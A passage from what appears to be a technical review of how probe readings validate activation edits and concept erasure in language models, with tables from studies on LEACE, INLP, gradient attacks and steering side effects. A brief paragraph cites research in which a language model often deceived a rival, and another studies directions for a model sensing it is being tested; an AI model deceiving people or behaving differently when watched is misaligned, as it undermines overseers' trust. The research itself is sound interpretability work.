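| Method | Purpose | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep | Set a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Set a new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Set a new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Set a new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
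| INLP | Remove the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Remove the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

These probes can clearly detect unwanted changes. Every edit in the table changes the non-target reading, and the gradient attacks change it greatly. The probes are therefore already better than a check that every edit is guaranteed to pass.

BERT turned out to be unusual, though. The published version of the study adds GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models built for research. It gives these final-layer reliabilities:

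| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| R-LACE | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PGD | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.94 | – | – |

Outside BERT, the gradient attacks are close to perfect. A harmonic mean of 0.98 requires both completeness and selectivity to be at least 0.96. INLP also scores higher than AlterRep in all three Pythia models, so removal's poor results in BERT do not hold for every model.

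Results were much the same in the layers below the final one. Gradient attacks had the highest reliability at every layer of every model except the last three layers of BERT, where AlterRep did better. In Pythia-160M, the linear methods did substantially better in the first and last layers than in between. Canby and colleagues suggest that models may encode number less linearly in their middle layers, but they acknowledge that not all of their results fit this explanation.

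### Is the judge biased towards its own kind?

The results above all come from neural-network validation probes, which had the highest accuracy. Using these probes might bias the results toward the gradient attacks, which also come from neural-network probes and may act on the same features. Canby and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with linear validation probes. The methods ranked in a very similar order, so the type of validation probe does not explain the success of the gradient attacks.

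In BERT's final layer, the type of judge did affect some scores. Linear judges gave INLP and R-LACE higher completeness but lower selectivity than neural-network judges did, and they also gave AlterRep lower selectivity. A linear judge can use only the kind of information that a linear edit can remove, so it tends to score a linear removal as successful. A neural network can also use information that the edit left behind in a nonlinear form. The lower selectivity scores mean that the edits' side effects looked worse under linear judges, so sharing a family with the judge did not help the edits on every measure.

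The edit and the probes that evaluate it are still connected in two other ways. One arises when researchers choose the strength of an edit. Canby and colleagues recommend the setting with the highest reliability, and their tables use it. The validation probes then help to design the edit as well as evaluate it. With about 305,000 test sentences, this adds little chance error, but anything the probes systematically miss now influences which edit is chosen. A third set of probes could do the final scoring, though it might miss the same things.

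The other connection, specific to gradient attacks, is that changes designed to fool one classifier often fool others trained separately on similar data. An attack that moves a validation probe to the intended reading may have rewritten the subject's number or exploited a weakness common to both probes, and the validation readings look the same in either case.

No published study seems to have scored the same edits with both their own edit probes and separate validation probes, which would show directly how much the edit probes inflate the scores. For INLP, the edit-probe result is already known, because its own probes return the same reading for every input after the projection. Using validation probes, Canby and colleagues measured a completeness of 0.33 for INLP in BERT, which means that one of the two values still had an average probability of about 0.83. No comparable result exists for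 non-target readings, which are the ones needed to assess specificity.

### New examples and independent labels

Training a second probe on new examples is the easiest way to make it independent of the first, but this can add almost nothing to the check. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions that supposedly capture whether a language model detects that it is being tested. Each direction is the difference between the average activation on prompts that announce an evaluation and the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six ordinary-use framings, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same task texts with every pair. The comparison covered ten models.

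Two directions built with the same pair of wordings but from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built with different wordings averaged a cosine of only 0.37. A single task was enough to recover a wording's direction with a cosine of 0.99.

These cosines determine how much a validation reading can change. Suppose a researcher makes an edit of length α orthogonal to one direction and checks it with the other. With a cosine of 0.9995, the reading can change by at most 0.03α, so the check is almost as uninformative as before. With a cosine of 0.37, it can change by up to 0.93α.

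Noël's directions depend unusually little on the choice of examples because the task text is held fixed. In another study's prompts, where the text varied, directions from separate halves agreed at 0.931. At that level of agreement, a fresh sample would allow a shift of up to 0.37α. These directions are also differences of means, and a trained probe with many weights and few examples would vary more. However, Canby and colleagues use 40% of a million sentences for each set of probes, so their probes probably vary little between samples.

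For a validation probe, varying how the examples express the concept matters more than collecting more examples. A fracture probe trained on X-rays from another hospital is more independent than one trained on more patients from the same hospital. But we can't tell from a cosine of 0.37 between two probe directions which probe is right, and both may miss what the network uses.

Independent labels address a narrower problem, that a validation probe may partly measure the target concept. Canby and colleagues could make the labels independent because they had two concepts with two values each. The thirteen X-ray findings have 8,192 possible combinations, and most would be too rare to balance. Even with independent labels, a probe can rely on the wrong coordinates, as the slanted gender probe did.

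### A theorem that decides the check

A linear probe trained on different examples or labels is still linear. For one important kind of edit, that alone determines the result of the check. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, and proves that, in a precisely defined sense, no linear probe can detect the concept after the edit.

By the theorem, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The "if" direction follows from Jensen's inequality. Suppose we judge a probe by a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. Its average loss on a class is at least the loss it would have if it gave every member the class's average score. Because the probe is linear, that average score is its score on the class's average activation. If all classes have the same average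 activation, they also have the same average score, so always guessing that score does at least as well as the probe.

To remove a concept, it is therefore enough to make the class means equal. LEACE is the way of doing so, among all affine maps (a linear map plus a constant), that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a concept with two values, the formula in the paper simplifies to

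h′ = h − (w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ)) Δμ,  with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where μ is the average activation, Δμ the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance of the activations. In the terms of Haufe and colleagues, it reads the concept with the filter w and subtracts it along the pattern Δμ.

The two-coordinate example from the discussion of filters shows the effect. There Δμ was (1, 0) and w was proportional to (1, −0.8). LEACE leaves coordinate 2 alone and replaces coordinate 1 with

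μ₁ + 0.8(h₂ − μ₂)

which is the best linear estimate of coordinate 1 from the background in coordinate 2. The concept's contribution disappears and the background stays. Ordinary projection along a steering direction is the special case in which the activations have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves, because the filter and the pattern then coincide.

Suppose a researcher removes "edema" with LEACE, trains a new linear probe for edema on the edited activations, and finds that it does no better than guessing. The theorem guarantees this result, apart from small errors in estimating the means, even if the probe is trained on new examples with balanced labels. The result therefore tests whether the code works, as do the readings after an orthogonalised edit.

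Two edits that both pass may affect the network very differently. *LEACE* also tests an older method called SAL, which satisfies the same condition but moves the activations further. The experiment removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of seven language models. In LLaMA-7B, the average prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. A model that ignored context and predicted words by their frequency would have had a loss of 2.90. Removing random directions had no effect. Both methods would have passed a test that used linear probes for parts of speech.

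### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it concerns average scores. In a simple example, gender z and profession y are each +1 or −1 and agree for 90% of people, and the only coordinate is x = z − 1.25y.

| Gender z | Profession y | Share of people | x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 45% | −0.25 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | 2.25 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | 0.25 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | −2.25 |

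The average of x is zero for both genders, so LEACE would change nothing, and logistic regression would give x a weight of zero. But the rule "negative x means gender +1" is right for 90% of people, because the sign of x indicates the profession. Ranking people by −x gives an AUROC of 0.81. Within either profession, x separates the genders perfectly.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes both points in general terms. A linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC when the class means are equal, and removing a concept over the whole dataset is not the same as removing it within each group of a task. Whether a linear check still detects the concept can therefore depend on whether the researcher reports loss or AUROC, and on whether they test all professions together or one at a time.

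The theorem also doesn't cover non-target concepts, but one can build a similar guarantee for them. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents a method that removes one concept while preserving the information a linear classifier can use to detect another. The paper applies it to the pixels of 10,000 face photographs, removing "smiling" and protecting "wears glasses", after making the two strongly correlated. The edited images tend to be darker around the eyes for people with glasses and lighter for people without them. The method preserves the linear evidence for glasses by exaggerating this visible difference. A linear probe for glasses would therefore detect no change, even though the change is visible in the images.

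### What other readers recover

A different family of probes can detect what linear probes miss. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) edited word vectors to remove gender, using kernels, which are similarity measures that let a linear method draw curved boundaries. For each kernel, they found a projection that hid gender from classifiers with that kernel, and trained a network to carry the change back to the original word vectors. They then trained several kinds of new classifier to recover gender from the edited vectors. Before any edit, classifiers with each kernel could predict gender with over 99% accuracy.

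| Kernel used to remove gender | Accuracy with the same kernel and settings | Same kernel, other settings | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 54% | – | 54% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 61% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 49% | 65% | 97% |

The neural network recovered gender almost perfectly after every edit. Even a polynomial kernel with slightly different settings could recover gender after an edit meant to protect against polynomial kernels. So a researcher who removed gender with one kernel and checked the result with the same kernel would have seen accuracy fall from 99% to 59%, even though almost all of the information remained.

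The probe with a sigmoid kernel gives the most worrying result. Its accuracy was above 99% on the original vectors, as good as any other probe's, but 49% after every edit, including those made with other kernels. A neural network could still predict gender from the edited vectors. A probe's accuracy on unedited data, the usual standard for judging it, is therefore no guide to how much gender information it will detect after an edit.

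Another measure did no better at distinguishing linear removal from removal with other kernels. Ravfogel and colleagues tested how strongly male and female names were associated with science and art. The strength of the association fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 for every kernel, including the linear one.

Later methods try to defeat all nonlinear classifiers at once. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) shows that earlier nonlinear methods left the genders distinguishable within each profession. Its method trains a series of encoders to reduce a kernel-based measure of dependence between the activation and the concept. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, that measure is zero only if the two are statistically independent. With a finite sample, one has to assume that any dependence is reasonably smooth,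 because sufficiently complicated functions can appear to link even independent variables. In practice, then, one cannot check an edit against every possible probe. *LEACE* conjectures that hiding a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the activation requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could hold the concept in encrypted form.

The strongest available probe still may not be the best measure of an edit's effect on behaviour, because the upper layers may not use whatever trace of gender it finds.

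### Reading at a later layer

Putting the validation probe at a later layer does take some of the network's computation into account. Suppose a coordinate is 2 or −2, with equal probability, when a concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. Both classes average zero, so by the theorem a linear probe does not detect the concept. But if the next layer computes the absolute value, the result is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and a linear probe there detects it every time.

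For this reason, *LEACE* edits every layer when it removes part-of-speech information from a whole model. It fits the edits one layer at a time, running the edited activations through the next layer before fitting that layer's edit. Fitting all the edits on the unedited model and then applying them together may fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

A probe at a later layer can detect a change that doesn't show at the edited layer, but its output is harder to interpret. If an edit to edema changes the fracture probe's output five layers later, the probe may have detected either a real change in how the network represents fractures or only what remains of the added vector.

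### Frozen and retrained probes

After an edit, researchers can keep using the validation probe they trained on unedited activations, which shows how that probe classifies the edited ones. They can also train a new probe on the edited activations to test whether the concept can still be detected.

Canby and colleagues deliberately keep their probes frozen. In causal probing, the network above the edit is also frozen and can't learn where the information has gone, so a probe retrained after the edit would overstate how much of that information the network can still use. Someone who wants to hide gender from future users of a dataset does need a retrained probe, because those users can train whatever models they like.

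The argument is right about which question matters, but a frozen probe can give a misleading answer. Neither the model nor the validation probe has trained on edited activations, as Canby and colleagues acknowledge, so these activations are outside the probe's training distribution. When a concept is gone, there is no reason to expect the probe to return either the label frequencies or the 50–50 output that they require of a perfect removal. If the probe did return the frequency of singular subjects in the test data, 69.8%, for every sentence, its output would carry no information about the subject, yet completeness would be 1 − 2 × 0.198, or 0.60. INLP's score of 0.33 in BERT may therefore mean that much of the information survived, or that the probe assigned high probability to the wrong labels, because completeness measures how far the probe's output is from 50–50 and not whether it is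 correct.

Retraining the probe after the edit avoids that problem, but the test then can't detect an edit that adds the same vector αu to every activation. The retrained probe can keep its old weights w_j and lower its offset by α w_j·u, which makes it exactly as accurate as before, for any direction u and any strength α. A researcher who retrains the fracture probe after such steering will always find that it detects fractures as well as before, even if the steered network produces gibberish. Subtracting the average shift before applying a frozen probe has the same effect.

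The two kinds of probe can give very different results even after an edit that does remove information. *LEACE* describes a classifier that predicts people's professions from BERT's activations on their biographies. For each profession, the paper compares the share of women whom the classifier correctly assigned to it with the share of men.

| Profession classifier | Accuracy | Typical gap between women and men |
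| --- | --- | --- |
| Before removing gender | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After removal, classifier frozen | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After removal, classifier retrained | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Removal appears to have eliminated more than half of the gap when the classifier is frozen, but most of the gap returns when the classifier is retrained. This can happen even though no linear classifier could predict gender across the whole dataset, because the gap compares men and women within one profession, where that guarantee does not apply. For a company that intends to keep using its old classifier, 0.084 is the right number.

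Even without edits, results can depend heavily on whether the probe is retrained or frozen. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained truth probes on trials in which a language model dealt with an ally, and tested them on trials with a rival, whom the model often deceived. For one wording of the instructions, a probe trained on that wording and a frozen probe trained on a reference wording both had perfect accuracy on the ally trials. On the same rival trials, the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. On a different task, however, a frozen probe fell to 0.282 while retrained probes reached 1.000. When a probe is retrained for each condition, both the probe and the activations change, so a difference in scores could come from either.

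Comparing a frozen probe with a retrained one roughly separates the damage that retraining can repair from the damage it can't. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a language model as it was trained on coding tasks. A probe frozen at the start fell from a score of 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe retrained at each stage fell only to 0.792, so retraining recovered about half of the loss. In a study by Duan, cited in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), retraining recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC lost after updates to other models. The coding paper warns against treating the recoverable part as a pure rotation of the activations and the rest as lost information, and the same caution applies to an edit.

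When a probe is retrained, it is also important to keep its examples separate from those used to compute the projection. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, computed a projection from a whole dataset and then tested for the concept in that same dataset. A new classifier's accuracy fell far below the 50% expected by chance, and almost to zero when the inputs were simple word counts.

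A small example shows why. Suppose the projection has made both class means zero, and the activations of one class along some line are 3, −1 and −2. To test a classifier on the point at 3, we leave that point out and recompute the means. The mean of its own class is now −1.5, and that of the other class is still 0. The point is closer to 0, so a nearest-mean classifier gets it wrong. Johansson proves that this happens to every point that doesn't lie exactly on the mean.

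If a classifier for a two-valued concept is always wrong, reversing its answers recovers the concept perfectly. Johansson could often recover the original labels perfectly after the projection by grouping together activations that were as different as possible. This worked even on random data that had never contained the concept, because the projection itself had encoded the labels in the arrangement of the points. Meanwhile, a standard measure of the distance between the two classes kept falling, which made the removal look successful. Computing the edit from one set of examples and testing it on another, as Canby and colleagues do, fixes this problem.

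## How well do probe readings predict changes in behaviour?

A check that sometimes fails can still be useful if it is right often enough. Researchers can measure how often probe readings are right by making many edits and comparing the readings with the network's behaviour after each edit. Ong and colleagues did this for thousands of pairs of edits and behaviours.

### A matrix of side effects

They used the language models Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 67 behaviours such as empathy, using analogies, detecting harmful intent and "initiative" (volunteering suggestions that the user did not ask for). For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered along that direction at five strengths on 96 prompts and generated four texts for each prompt at each strength, or about 128,000 texts per model across all behaviours.

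Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every text for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength, then averaged the slopes over the prompts. These averages form a matrix M, where M_ij is the effect on behaviour j of an edit meant for behaviour i.

The largest side effect in Gemma-3-4B came from steering towards clear explanations of policy, which raised initiative by 1.09 points over the full range of steering strengths. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering along random directions moved the scores by about 0.007. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In this pattern, many edits make the model either more expansive or more terse, and other behaviours change as well. But subtracting the pattern leaves about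 half of the significant side effects largely unchanged.

### Three predictions from the same probes

Ong and colleagues trained a linear probe for each behaviour on unsteered text, to predict the judge's score from the activation. Let r_j be the weight vector of the probe for behaviour j, and v_i the direction of the edit for behaviour i. They used the probes to predict M_ij in three ways:

- **Direct:** v_i · r_j, which is the shift α w_j·u from the circular check, apart from the factor α.
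- **Propagated:** (Wv_i) · r_j, where W is a linear map that estimates the activation at the probe's layer from the activation at the edited layer. They fitted W on unsteered text too.
- **Measured:** Δh_i · r_j, where Δh_i is the change that the edit actually causes at the probe's layer.

Only the measured version requires running the edited network. Researchers would get it by putting validation probes a few layers above their edit.

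The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured side effects. The first number in each cell is for ranking the behaviours that one edit affects, and the second is for ranking the edits that affect one behaviour. The table also includes two other methods for comparison. One takes the cosine between the two steering directions. The other copies side effects that have already been measured. For the first number, it copies them from the edit with the most similar steering direction, and for the second, from the behaviour with the most similar probe.

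| Prediction | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine between steering directions | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.23 |
| Direct | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Propagated | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.35 / 0.37 |
| Measured | 0.33 / 0.27 | 0.45 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.35 |
| Copied from the most similar edit or behaviour | 0.47 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
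| Estimated score of a perfect prediction | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.89 |

A perfect prediction would score below 1 because the measured side effects contain noise. Ong and colleagues estimated the score it would get, shown in the last row, from how well results on one half of the prompts matched results on the other half.

All the probe-based predictions are better than chance but score far below the last row. Running the edited network helps surprisingly little. The measured version was significantly better than the propagated one in only one of the six comparisons, and significantly worse in another. Ong and colleagues suggest that steering can push activations outside the range on which the probes were trained, while the linear map's estimates stay closer to that range.

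### Most of the error comes from the probes

The measured version's errors cannot come from the map W, so comparing it with the propagated version separates the map's share of the error from the probe's. For Gemma-3-12B, a perfect prediction would score 0.890, the measured version scored 0.447, and a propagated version with a fixed setting for W scored 0.326. The propagated version's total shortfall is therefore 0.564, of which the map accounts for 0.121 and the probe for 0.443, or 79%. The probe accounted for 90% of the shortfall for Gemma-3-4B and all of it for Qwen.

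"Probe error" here covers everything that happens between the probe's layer and the judge's score, including what later layers do to the edit. It could mean that no linear reading at that layer would predict behaviour well. Ong and colleagues tested this by fitting new weight vectors to predict the measured side effects from the activation changes. They fitted the vectors on all edits but one, then predicted the side effects of the edit left out. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.65 to 0.70, compared with 0.16 to 0.23 when they shuffled the labels that matched edits to side effects.

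So the activations at that layer contain much more linear information about side effects than the probes extract. They extract less because their training on unsteered text did not fit their weights to how much each component of an edit affects the output. But fitting the better weight vectors requires steering the model and scoring the results, which is the behavioural measurement that the probes were supposed to replace.

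### Why cosine similarity falls short

The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, but the side effects of steering often depend on which behaviour is steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, so the cosine must give the wrong sign for at least one effect in each of those pairs.

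A prediction that uses a separate probe avoids this problem. Suppose behaviours A and B have steering directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and probes with weight vectors (1, −1) and (0.5, 1). The cosine between the steering directions is 0.6, but the edit for A shifts B's reading by +0.5, and the edit for B shifts A's reading by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

If the edits are the probes' own weight vectors, the edit for A shifts B's score by α w_A·w_B, where α is the edit's strength. With unit vectors and equal strengths, the edit for B shifts A's score by the same amount. The circular check therefore cannot show a side effect that runs in only one direction, even if the network has one.

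Ong and colleagues also tested how much of the variation in side effects the cosine explained for behaviours left out of the fit. The plain cosine explained at most 19%, and the best of several adjusted versions 23%. On a subset of 26 edits to Gemma-3-4B, cosines between the trained probes' weight vectors explained none of the variation.

A common safety check measures the cosine between a steering direction and the direction for refusing harmful requests. In all three models, this cosine had a slightly negative correlation with the measured effect on refusal. The confidence intervals exclude correlations above 0.19, so a low cosine is poor evidence that an edit does not change refusal behaviour.

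Other work has had more success predicting behaviour from geometry. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studies emotions in a speech model and computes each emotion's direction separately from two groups of speakers. The two directions for "angry" had a cosine of 0.65, hardly more than the 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise". "Happy" was just as hard to tell from "surprise", while "sad" was well separated from every other emotion. The emotions with narrow margins were the ones that steering failed to produce. Using separate groups matters because about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared when their directions no longer shared speakers.

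*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that correcting for the overlap between directions reduces interference between values. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.601, and steering with the "nervous" vector also made the model more careless. But this side effect was only 18% as large as the main effect, so the correlation predicted its sign correctly but its size poorly.

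These results are compatible with Ong and colleagues' if a large overlap between directions is a sign of possible side effects but a small overlap doesn't rule them out. Hahm and colleagues' experiment with fictitious characters is consistent with this interpretation. Removing the overlap between the two traits' directions lowered the second trait's highest rate by only 10 percentage points for two of the characters, and the rate rose by 10 points for the third. The same kind of steering did not produce the second trait in a model that had not been trained on text about the characters.

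### What the readings get right

The probes are better at predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. Ong and colleagues checked the signs of the 10% of side effects that the propagated version predicted to be largest. The predicted signs were right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models, whereas always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

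Some of those flagged effects turned out to be small. Among the ones that were in the largest tenth, the predicted sign was right 90% to 97% of the time, but the flagged group contained only about a fifth of the largest side effects. Flagging half of all the combinations caught 62% to 69% of the largest side effects, and the predicted sign was right in 85% to 88% of those cases.

The plain cosine did nearly as well on this test, with 66%, 75% and 67% of the flagged signs correct, and the difference from the propagated version was not statistically significant in any model. The cosine's symmetry guarantees some errors, but evidently not mainly among the effects it predicts to be largest. The cosine also requires a working steering direction for both behaviours, whereas a probe can cover behaviours that nobody knows how to steer.

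The probes are less useful for predicting the size of a side effect than knowledge of which behaviours change easily. Of the five behaviours with the largest average change under other edits, 42% to 54% are among the largest side effects, compared with 25% to 34% of the propagated version's top five. A researcher who can run only a few behavioural tests would do better to start with the behaviours that earlier edits changed most, and use the probes to guess the direction of the change.

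### How far these numbers carry over

The edits in this experiment are differences of means, while a probe-derived edit may follow a probe's weights. The correlations could well be lower for such edits, since *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that the directions that move a probe's reading most efficiently are usually not the ones that best change the output.

The scores in the table also leave out the behaviours that the probes detected poorly. They cover only behaviours whose probes had an AUROC of at least 0.76 in five of the six types of prompt (42, 37 and 46 of the 67 behaviours). With all 67 included, the correlations fell to 0.13–0.32 for the direct version, 0.16–0.30 for the propagated one and 0.21–0.37 for the measured one.

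The judge's scores are also open to doubt. They agreed closely with those of a second language model from a different family, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the texts that both scored, but much less closely with human ratings. One of the researchers rated texts for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. Agreement ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and reached the preset standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours. The same judge supplied both the labels for the probes and the measured side effects, so any quirk in its scoring could also make the probes look more predictive than they are.

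### Does a more accurate probe predict behaviour better?

Researchers usually choose a validation probe by its accuracy on unedited activations. In Ong and colleagues' data, this accuracy was only weakly related to how well the side effects on a behaviour could be predicted, with rank correlations of −0.30, −0.08 and 0.24 in the three models. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similarly weak relationship for the intended effect of steering. Across 50 behaviours, the distance between activations with and without the behaviour explained 0.2% of the variation in how well steering worked.

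In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether unedited models whose syntax is easier to probe also handle syntax better. They trained three kinds of probe to recover parse trees from the activations of 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, which has 67 test suites of 1,000 sentence pairs each. A model passes on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

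None of the three probes' scores significantly predicted the models' overall accuracy on BLiMP. For the structural probe, the best known of the three, the fit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, which 32 models are too few to distinguish from zero. There could still be a modest relationship, but the study rules out using probe accuracy as a substitute for testing on BLiMP.

Two of the three probes significantly predicted performance on anaphor agreement, such as the choice between "himself" and "herself", but no probe did so for any of BLiMP's other 12 grammatical phenomena. Agarwal and colleagues are wary of that result because a control probe trained on word meanings instead of syntax also predicted performance on one of the phenomena. A probe's results can apparently reflect a model's general quality, or correlate with a single test by chance.

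They then checked, for individual sentences in four of the hardest test suites, whether the structural probe had found the link that decides the answer, such as the one between a subject and its verb, and whether the model had preferred the right sentence. For three of the suites, the two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time in most models, close to the 50% expected from two independent coin tosses.

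A probe aimed more directly at the judgement can do better. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares a linear reading of grammaticality with the probabilities the model assigns. In small models, the reading was up to 13.4 percentage points worse at telling the grammatical sentence in a pair from the ungrammatical one. The gap shrank with model size, and in some large models the reading was up to 6.9 points better. Where the reading is more accurate than the model's own choices, it must sometimes be right when the model is wrong, so it still predicts those choices imperfectly.

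### Edits that move the reading but not the answer

Several experiments on factual errors have compared probe readings with behaviour more directly, by pushing activations along the direction of a probe that detects the error. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a probe detected hallucinations in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The edits moved activations by up to three standard deviations either way along the probe's direction, which necessarily changes the probe's reading, but they corrected no hallucinated answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. The paper acknowledges that editing one position in one layer may have been too weak. The models may also not have known the right answers, in which case changing the "hallucination" reading could not have supplied them.

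*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) avoided that second problem by studying medical questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. Liu tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The correlation between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on it was −0.002.

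That correlation is weaker evidence against probe readings than it looks. Always guessing the more common class would have given the probe an accuracy of 66.7%, so its readings were noisy to begin with. And if steering has no real effect on average, there may be little variation between questions for any reading to predict. Stronger evidence comes from Liu's removal of the failure signal with LEACE, which lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions did not lower it. The failure direction evidently overlapped with something the model needed to answer the questions, and the failure probe could not have revealed this overlap.

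The opposite mismatch can also occur, where behaviour changes by a similar amount but the reading changes less. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They found a small set of directions encoding one bit of the state, and flipped that bit in the activation without changing the written text. In the two versions of the task, the model then computed its next step from the flipped bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

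On the first version, Shih and colleagues also tried a function vector, a steering vector built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. It produced the desired next state 64% of the time, nearly as often as the bit flip, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that encoded the bit. It was 2.19 times as long as the bit flip and had a median cosine of 0.254 with it, so it would have moved a reading along the flip's direction only about 0.56 times as far as the flip did. Later layers may have converted the rest of the vector into the same bit, as they point out, or the vector may have pushed the model towards the answer by another route. Neither the reading at the edited layer nor the success rate can distinguish between these explanations.

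## How should a behavioural check be built, and what can it miss?

A behavioural check runs the edited network and compares its output with what the edit should produce. Correcting one concept can warrant a change in another, as with edema and lung opacity, so requiring that nothing else change is often the wrong standard.

Before making the edit, researchers therefore have to work out how much each output should change. The most direct way is to change only the target concept in the input and record how the unedited network responds.

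### Matched inputs and the expected change

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of matched inputs built from restaurant reviews. Klein used it in the experiments on food and service. Crowdworkers took 2,299 real reviews and rewrote them to change the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping everything else the same. The collection has 15,089 texts, and five people labelled each one. For 99% of the rewritten aspects, the majority label matched the intended change.

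Let x be a review with negative service, x′ its rewritten version with positive service, and N the network's output. The expected change is

N(x′) − N(x)

An activation edit that sets service to "positive" while the network processes x should change the output by the same amount. The table gives the average change in star rating when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for human raters and for a BERT model fine-tuned to predict the rating.

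| Aspect | Change in human ratings | Change in BERT's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT's ratings respond more strongly to service than people's do. If an edit to service raises BERT's rating by 1.42 stars, the edit looks excessive against the human figure, which is 0.44 stars lower, but it matches BERT's own. Specificity should be judged against BERT's figure, because the difference comes from the network and not from the edit.

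Abraham and colleagues tested several methods of predicting these changes, including INLP, a probe-derived edit. INLP tied for the best score on the direction of the change, but it predicted the size less well than a simple baseline, which was the best method overall. The baseline finds a different review with the desired opinions and uses the network's rating of that review.

Holding everything else constant is also a choice, and it is questionable when the target concept affects other concepts. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) start from an explicit causal graph of the concepts in a text, such as a CV or a description of a patient. They change one concept, recalculate the concepts that depend on it while keeping the random noise fixed, and have a language model write the new text.

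In the X-ray example, this method would remove the opacity along with the edema, whereas a crowdworker told to change only edema would leave the opacity in place. The first version is right if the doctor wants to know what the network would predict for a patient who never had edema, and the second if the doctor can see the opacity and knows it has another cause. Toker and colleagues acknowledge that their texts are synthetic, and the expected changes are only as accurate as the causal graph.

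### Cause and Isolate scores

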